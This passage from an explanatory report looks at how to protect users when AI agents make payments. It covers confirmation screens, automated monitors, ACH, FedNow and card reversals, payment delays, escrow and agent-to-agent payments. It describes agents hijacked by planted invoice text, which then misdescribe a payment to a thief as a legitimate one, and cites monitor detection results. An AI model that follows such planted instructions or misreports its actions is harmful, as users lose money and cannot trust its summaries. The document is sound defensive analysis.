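| Hossain and colleagues, fullest prompt | 75.8% | $132 |

The higher rates may be too optimistic for payments. Half of the requests in Hossain and colleagues' study were bad, and people who rarely see a bad request will probably look less carefully. The fullest prompt took a median of 33 seconds, compared with 16 for the ordinary one, and people who saw it rejected 14% of the legitimate requests. If each wrongly rejected payment costs $2 to sort out, asking costs about 28 cents more and the $167 threshold rises to $260.

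People also misjudge how well they check. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an agent and were often highly confident while missing hidden defects in its work. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a new display that helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. A designer who asks users whether a confirmation screen works may therefore get a misleading answer.

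Supervision can still protect people from some tricks. When participants in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) supervised an agent on manipulative websites, they were less likely to fall for the manipulation in 14 of 16 tasks, though dividing their attention had drawbacks.

### What a good confirmation shows

A confirmation should show who will receive the money, how much, and how the payment differs from the user's instruction. Citibank's warning before the Revlon payment left out the amount. For the bakery's tenfold error, a better screen would read: "You asked to pay the mill's $480 invoice. This payment is $4,800, which is $4,320 more."

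| What the screen shows | Where the information comes from | Mistake it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Order and invoice amounts | The order and the bakery's accounts | $4,800 instead of $480 |
| Earlier payments for this invoice | The bank's records | A second $480 |
| Account name, and whether the user has paid it before | The payee's bank and the user's bank | A stranger's or thief's account |

The details on the confirmation screen should not come from the agent's summary. An agent taken over by planted text may describe a payment to a thief as a payment to the mill. The screen should come from the bank or from software that the agent can't write to, like the trusted surface on which users sign mandates. In Hossain and colleagues' design, a separate recorder supplies the details of the action, and the approval covers only those details. If the agent changes the account number afterwards, it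 needs a new approval.

The screen should also show whether the user can still cancel the payment, and until when. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, recommends showing users whether an action can be undone. *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) found that few people notice when someone has turned their agent against them, and that warnings work best when they interrupt the task and are easy to check. A link to the original invoice helps more than a general notice about fraud.

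Payments to new payees or for unusual amounts need a stronger check than clicking a button. If the mill's account number is new, the bakery's owner should call the mill at a phone number from an old invoice. A second person could approve an unusually large payment on a separate device. A user working alone could instead type in the amount from the invoice, which might keep them from approving the payment without thinking.

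Confirmation also has legal effects. If the bakery tells Bank A that orders above $1,000 need the owner's approval, that instruction binds the bank like any other restriction on orders. But a homeowner who clicks "yes" to a $4,800 payment will struggle to argue that it was unauthorised.

### Users who want full delegation

Many people use an AI agent so that they don't have to think about each payment, and the Consumer Bankers Association names less mental effort as a main benefit. Suppose a household makes 30 payments a month of $50 each. With the inputs from the first example, asking about every payment takes $15 worth of time and prevents an average of $4.50 in losses. Bank of America's view is that a person should approve money leaving an account. Applying that to every small bill would cost this household more than it saved.

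A confirmation threshold lets small mistakes through. Riedl and Desai mention a shopping agent that bought a dozen eggs for $31.43. At that price, asking the user to confirm is worthwhile only if more than about one in 19 such purchases goes wrong. The user may prefer to accept an occasional mistake of this size.

An agent that asks for confirmation too often can leave users less protected than one that rarely asks, because users turn the prompts off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of AI agents mishandling files, and in 80 of them actions went ahead under automatic approval. Anthropic found that 62% of its coding tool's users had at some point turned off permission prompts or told the tool to stop asking about shell commands.

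Standing rules don't necessarily solve this. Some of Yan's participants could set rules in advance for actions such as spending money, choosing whether the assistant should always do them, never do them or ask first. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the actions they hadn't requested when the assistant asked about them.

A better compromise may be to ask for approval of a plan instead of each payment. Users of Anthropic's coding tool rejected 39% of the plans it proposed but only 3% of individual permission requests. Plans may need changes more often, but people also seem to read them more carefully. An agent could show the household one list of the month's bills, with amounts and payees, and ask again only if a bill differs from the list.

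### Whether a second model can replace the person

In Anthropic's test, an automated AI-based check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that people mostly approved, and its performance did not decline as the session went on. Hossain and colleagues' monitor, which traces where an agent's data came from, detected 89% of 120 violations and raised false alarms on 4% of legitimate actions. When the monitor could also block actions, one agent carried out 6 harmful actions in 120 test runs instead of 52, and completed 100 legitimate tasks instead of 104.

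These results strongly support using an automated check as a filter. Suppose a check for payments performed as well as Hossain and colleagues' monitor and one payment in 100 was wrong. It would flag about 5% of payments, and roughly 18% of those would be wrong. With the other inputs unchanged, the user should review flagged payments above about $9 and unflagged payments only above about $1,460. The household with 30 small bills would then be asked to confirm one or two of them a month.

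Neither test measured mistaken payments, and the calculation assumes that the check and the person miss different errors. As with two AI agents sharing dual control, the checking model should be different from the first and be given different information. In this case, it should get the user's instruction and the bank's records instead of the invoice's text. But those records don't show whether the mill has really moved its account, so the owner still has to call the mill.

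## Delay, cancellation and recovery after payment

Some wrong payments will get past every limit and confirmation. Whether the user can then get the money back depends mainly on the payment rail and how soon someone notices.

| Rail | When the payment is final | Who can bring the money back | Grounds | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fedwire | When the Federal Reserve credits the receiving bank or sends it the order | Recipient's bank, if it agrees | Unauthorised or mistaken order | None fixed |
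| FedNow, RTP | On settlement, within seconds | Recipient's bank, if it agrees | Any the bank accepts | FedNow's guideline is to ask within 60 days |
| ACH credit | On settlement, but open to reversal | Sender, through its bank | Duplicate, wrong recipient, wrong amount, some wrong dates | Five banking days after settlement |
| Debit and credit cards | The merchant is paid within days but can lose the money for months | Card issuer, by chargeback | Fraud, non-delivery, duplicate, wrong amount | Often about 120 days |
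| Stablecoin | When the blockchain confirms it, within seconds or minutes | Recipient | Any | None |

According to the Federal Register (2025), Fedwire settles payments of under $10 billion immediately and with finality. The Federal Reserve's *Appendix A to Subpart B of Part 210* calls the receiving bank's credit "final and irrevocable when made", and the Federal Reserve uses the same words for FedNow. RTP, which The Clearing House runs, settles payments of up to $10 million with finality at any hour.

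A bank can owe its customer a refund even when the payment is final between banks. Suppose a thief uses a stolen password to send $480 from the homeowner's account over FedNow. The homeowner's bank can't pull the payment back, but the Federal Reserve's commentary confirms that the bank still owes any refund Regulation E requires. The bank then bears the loss unless the recipient's bank agrees to return the money.

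### Reversals and requests

A reversal takes the money back unless someone on the recipient's side stops it, while a request for return moves money only if the recipient's side agrees. Chargebacks work like reversals. ACH offers both reversals and requests, but FedNow and RTP offer only requests.

Nacha, the association that writes the ACH network's rules, lets a sender reverse a payment only for certain errors. Nacha's *Reversals and Enforcement* lists duplicates, wrong recipients, wrong amounts, some wrong dates and certain payroll payments to departing employees. The reversal must reach the recipient's bank within five banking days of settlement. If the bakery's payment settles on a Monday, the deadline is normally the following Monday, so an owner who checks the account once a month will usually miss it.

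The three honest mistakes fit this list well:

- In case (a), the bakery can't take back only the extra $4,320, because a reversal must have the same amount as the original payment. It reverses the whole $4,800 and sends a correct payment of $480.
- In case (b), it reverses the second $480. According to Nacha's *RMAG Originator Essentials* (2024), a duplicate is the one error that needs no correcting payment.
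- In case (c), it reverses the $480 sent to the other company and pays the mill.

In case (d), the bakery could argue that the thief was the wrong recipient, but the thief will probably have emptied the account by then.

Even a proper reversal can fail. According to Nacha's guide, the recipient's bank doesn't have to process it and may return it if the account is short of funds. If the mill has only $3,000 in its account, its bank may return the $4,800 reversal, and the bakery can't reverse a smaller amount instead.

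A sender also can't reverse a payment because it regrets the purchase, so the rule doesn't help a bakery whose agent bought cake flour instead of bread flour. The recipient's bank can send back an improper reversal, within two banking days for a business account and about 60 days for a consumer's. Nacha can impose fines of up to $500,000 for violations that are wilful or reckless and involve at least 500 entries or $500,000 in total. An AI agent that wrongly concluded it had made hundreds of mistaken payments could do a lot of damage by reversing them, so a person should approve reversals.

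Since October 2024, Nacha's *Risk Management Topics* has allowed a sender's bank to request the return of an ACH payment for any reason. The recipient's bank may refuse, but since April 2025 it has had to reply within ten banking days. The sender's bank must indemnify the recipient's bank for complying, so it may be reluctant to ask on behalf of a customer it doesn't trust.

FedNow's process is faster. The recipient's bank can agree, refuse, return part of the money or say that it is investigating. The Federal Reserve Banks' *FedNow Service Operating Procedures* (2026) strongly recommend that the bank answer by midnight on the next business day, or within ten business days if it needs to investigate. The 60-day guideline doesn't apply to requests that report fraud, for which RTP has its own guidelines, listed in The Clearing House's *Document Library*.

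A request is most likely to succeed if the recipient doesn't want the money. Nacha's *Proposed Modifications to the Rules* (2026) would require a bank to return an ACH credit that its customer declines, unless the account doesn't have enough money, the law prohibits the return, or the bank itself has a claim on the money. An honest stranger in case (c) could therefore have the money returned by declining the payment.

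### A 30-minute right to cancel

Regulation E gives consumers a much stronger right when they send money abroad. A consumer can cancel most international remittances within 30 minutes of paying, for any reason, as long as the recipient hasn't collected the money or received it in an account. The company that sent the remittance must refund everything, including its fees, within three business days. If the consumer scheduled the transfer at least three business days ahead, they can instead cancel until three business days before it is due to go out.

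Suppose the homeowner's agent sends $4,800 to a tile maker in Portugal at 10:00, and the homeowner notices at 10:20 that the invoice was for $480. If the money hasn't arrived, the homeowner can cancel without explaining whose mistake it was. The right to cancel doesn't depend on whether the agent is a tool, who received the password or what "unauthorized" means.

The refund doesn't depend on the payment system either. According to the Federal Reserve's commentary, the company must honour a valid cancellation even if it has already sent the money over Fedwire and can't reverse the wire. The company can avoid that risk by waiting 30 minutes before it sends anything, so the rule encourages a delay, although it doesn't require one.

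The rule has one serious weakness as a model for AI agents, which is that the 30 minutes start at the payment even if the consumer doesn't yet know about it. Someone who pays in person knows at once, but if an agent pays at 3 a.m., the period ends while its user is asleep. A cooling-off period for agents should start when the user receives a notice, and shouldn't run overnight.

### Holding suspicious payments

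Since October 2024, UK banks have been able to delay an outgoing payment if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud by someone other than the payer. Payments normally have to arrive by the end of the next business day. A bank that suspects such fraud can wait until the end of the fourth business day after it received the order, so it could hold a payment ordered on Monday until Friday. The bank must use the time to investigate, and it must cover any interest or charges the delay causes. It must normally tell the customer about the delay and the reasons for it by the end of the next business day.

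This rule could cover the planted command in case (d), since a fraudster wrote it, but it doesn't cover the bakery's own mistakes, because nobody acted dishonestly.

American rules allow a similar pause at the recipient's bank. Under the eCFR's *Funds Transfers Through the FedNow Service* (2022), that bank can ask for more time if it has reasonable cause to believe the recipient isn't entitled to the money. The Federal Reserve Banks' procedures let it accept a payment without crediting the customer. The bank then has until midnight on the next business day to decide, and it must return the money if it rejects the payment.

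Nacha's rules for ACH payments let the recipient's bank delay access to a payment that it suspects someone obtained under "false pretenses". The bank can also return the payment on its own initiative by the second banking day after settlement. A payment meets the definition of false pretenses if someone induced it by misrepresenting their identity, their authority or who owns an account. Unlike the British refund scheme, the definition doesn't require that a person was deceived, so it should cover a payment that an AI agent makes because of an invoice with a false claim that a supplier has changed banks. It might not cover a payment that the agent makes because of a bare command to pay a certain account, since the command doesn't misrepresent anything.

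All these holds are optional and depend on someone reading the warnings, which nobody did in *Studco*.

### Choosing the rail

An agent should use the most reversible rail that suits the payment. For the bakery, that could mean a credit card if the mill accepts one without a surcharge, and ACH otherwise. The agent would use FedNow only for bills due the same day.

An agent that looks only at fees will often choose a different rail. If one $480 payment in 100 goes to the wrong party, the expected loss per payment is $2.40 on a rail where the payer recovers half the money on average, and $4.80 on a rail where the payer recovers nothing. The second rail is worth using only if it saves more than $2.40 per payment in fees or its speed is worth the difference. As with spending limits, ordinary code should enforce the choice.

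### Waiting before the payment goes out

Cancelling a payment is easiest before the bank receives the order. The agent can put each payment in a queue, and ordinary software sends it to the bank after a set delay. Until then, the user can delete it without anyone else's consent. The agent must not be able to shorten the delay.

The bakery can also send Bank A the order with a later execution date, which leaves time to cancel it under section 4A-211 without the bank's consent. Like a limit set at the bank, this protection still works if someone takes over the provider's systems, provided the agent's credentials can't change the date. Bank A has to hold the order until that date, because neither Fedwire nor FedNow accepts orders for a later day unless the Federal Reserve Bank has agreed in writing.

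The right delay depends on the sum and the payee. The formula below is another simple model worked out for this comparison. Let *S* be the expected loss from a payment if nobody has time to cancel it. Suppose that half of the undetected errors come to light in every *h* hours, and that each hour of waiting costs *c*. After *t* hours, the expected cost is

*S* × 2^(−*t*/*h*) + *c* × *t*

which is lowest when

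*t* = *h* × log₂(*S* × ln 2 / (*c* × *h*))

If the result is negative, the payment should go out at once. The table assumes that half of the remaining undetected errors are found every four hours and that waiting costs 10 cents an hour. It also assumes that one in 100 payments to usual suppliers is wrong, with half the money recoverable, and that one in 20 payments to new payees is wrong, with none of it recoverable.

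| Payment | Expected loss without a delay | Best delay |
|---|---|---|
| $40 to the usual yeast supplier | $0.20 | None |
| $480 to the mill | $2.40 | 8 hours |
| $4,800 to the mill | $24 | 22 hours |
| $480 to a new payee | $24 | 22 hours |
| $4,800 to a new payee | $240 | 35 hours |

A tenfold increase in the expected loss adds only about 13 hours, so even large payments to strangers don't need a delay of weeks. The delay should count only hours when someone is likely to check the payment. The model also assumes that someone eventually checks, and a delay achieves nothing if nobody does.

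### Card holds

Card payments already involve some of this waiting. When a customer orders online, the card issuer reserves the money, and many shops collect it only when they ship the goods. If the bakery's agent orders an unwanted oven on Monday and the shop plans to ship it on Wednesday, the owner can ask the shop on Tuesday to cancel the order. If the shop agrees, the reservation ends and no refund is needed. Reservations usually last about a week, which is too short for goods made to order.

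Escrow works over longer periods because a third party holds the money until delivery. The agent shouldn't be able to release the money by itself, since agents in the simulated second-hand market often confirmed deals before the goods had arrived. It is safer to require a courier's delivery record or a person's confirmation before the money is released.

### Alerts and revocation

Alerts shorten the delay that a payment needs. If half of the undetected errors were discovered every hour instead of every four hours, the best delay for the $480 payment to the mill would fall from eight hours to four. An alert is most useful when the payment enters the queue, because the user can still stop it. The alert should show the amount, payee and release time, and include a cancel button.

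Too many alerts have the same effect as too many confirmation prompts. The household with 30 small bills might prefer one daily list and a separate alert for any new payee.

When something does go wrong, the user needs one control that stops everything. It should

1. stop the queue, so that no further payment goes out;
2. cancel orders that are already at the bank with a later date;
3. disable the agent's passwords, keys and card tokens;
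4. notify the bank that neither the agent nor its provider may make transfers any longer.

The control should send the bank that notice itself and save the reply, because disabling the agent in the provider's app may not end a consumer's liability under Regulation E. The control can't recall payments the bank has already executed, so it should also list them with their reversal deadlines.

### Records for a dispute

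Zhang and colleagues treat record-keeping as a separate stage of an AI agent's payment, one that links each payment to the original intent and the observed outcome. A bank statement contains only the payment, but the user needs different evidence for different claims.

| Claim | Most useful records |
|---|---|
| ACH reversal for a wrong amount | The invoice, the order sent and the settlement date |
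| Duplicate payment | The number on each order and the bank's replies |
| Provider exceeded its instructions | The user's exact words and the agent's steps |
| Planted text | The original file, unaltered |
| Payment after the user withdrew permission | The notice to the bank, with its date and time |

The agent must not be able to edit these records, because an attacker who controlled it could then remove the evidence. The user should also keep a copy outside the provider's systems, since the dispute may be with the provider. Article 4A gives a business up to a year to object to a debit, so deleting the log after 90 days is too soon.

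### What reversibility costs

Some payers make false claims. Nacha describes fraud in which the person who disputes a payment is the one who benefited from it. A shopper who regrets a purchase can now falsely blame an AI agent for it. A complete log would help honest merchants as much as honest users.

Senders can abuse reversals too. In 2021, Nacha tightened its rules to deter improper reversals and stated explicitly that a sender may not reverse a payment because nobody funded it. Without that rule, a payroll company could take back employees' wages because their employer hadn't paid the company.

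Recipients charge for these risks. The Consumer Bankers Association explains that card networks fund zero liability and chargebacks through merchant fees, which merchants can pass on in their prices. Reversible payments also require someone who can cover a shortfall. PolicyRisk's *Fed Revises Payment System Risk Guidelines* summarises a Federal Reserve proposal for a new, limited type of central bank account that couldn't be used for ACH. One likely reason is that a late return or reversal can leave an account short after the money has gone.

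A right to cancel also makes sellers wait. If the bakery could cancel for 24 hours, the mill might not load its truck until the next day. This delay matters little for most bills, because the agent knows the due date and can queue the payment early, but it matters much more for concert tickets or an emergency plumber. The user should be able to release an urgent payment by hand, ideally on a separate device, because fraudsters often claim that a payment is urgent.

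### Payments between agents

Payments between AI agents are moving towards cheap payment systems in which nobody can reverse a transaction. An agent may need to pay another agent a cent for one piece of data, thousands of times a day. An online card payment typically costs the merchant about 30 cents plus a percentage of the price, so the fee would be about 30 times the sale. Zhang and colleagues add that card networks are poorly suited to frequent small payments because they authorise each one separately.

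Giving up reversal is sensible for one-cent payments. If an agent makes 1,000 such payments and one in 100 brings nothing in return, the user loses 10 cents, and no dispute process could recover that for less. A cap on the agent's total spending protects the user better than a right to reverse payments.

Agents looking for lower prices may use the same rails for larger payments, which the Consumer Bankers Association warns could benefit consumers in the short run but harm them later. The payer recovers a mistaken stablecoin payment only if the recipient returns it. The largest issuers can freeze tokens at a particular address, which may stop a thief from spending them, but a freeze doesn't by itself return the money, and issuers are unlikely to impose one over a $480 payment.

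Many of these payments also go out before the buyer receives anything. In x402, the agent pays and then waits for the server to deliver. Zhang and colleagues call the lack of a link between payment and delivery "payment–service decoupling". If the server doesn't deliver, the buyer may have nobody to complain to. A card network can order a merchant's bank to repay. Reid and colleagues describe open environments like x402's as having no central governing authority.

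Escrow can restore some of this protection. Mao and colleagues describe how it works on Virtuals, a platform where AI agents trade with each other. Two agents sign an agreement, and the payment and the finished work go into escrow. A third agent, the evaluator, checks whether the work meets the terms, and the money then goes to the seller or back to the buyer. ERC-8183, a standard proposed for Ethereum in March 2026, generalises this design and allows additions such as payment in stages.

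The evaluator is the weak point in escrow. Mao and colleagues point out that it creates a new target for attack, and a false claim that misleads the buyer's agent may well mislead an evaluator built on the same model. The evaluator also can't physically inspect goods, for example by weighing a delivery of flour. Escrow works best when ordinary code can check the result, such as whether a file arrived and matches its description.

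A smart contract that holds payment in escrow can also refund it automatically. It could do so if the seller misses a delivery deadline, or if the buyer cancels within the first 30 minutes, as remittance senders can. If the bakery's agent pays a stranger or a thief for a new order of flour, the money comes back because neither delivers any. But if the agent agrees to pay $4,800 for $480 worth of flour and the mill delivers it, the contract pays the mill $4,800, because it checks what the agents agreed to, not what the bakery wanted. Escrow also doesn't help with an invoice for flour the bakery has already received, since there is no delivery left to wait for.

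These tools were still immature in early 2026. Mao and colleagues describe ERC-8183 as a draft and say that the escrow and dispute features of a rival protocol, from the cryptocurrency exchange OKX, are still to come. Until such features are reliable, a designer could let agents use irreversible payment rails only for tiny payments from a small prepaid balance, and use cards or ACH for any payment the user would want to recover.
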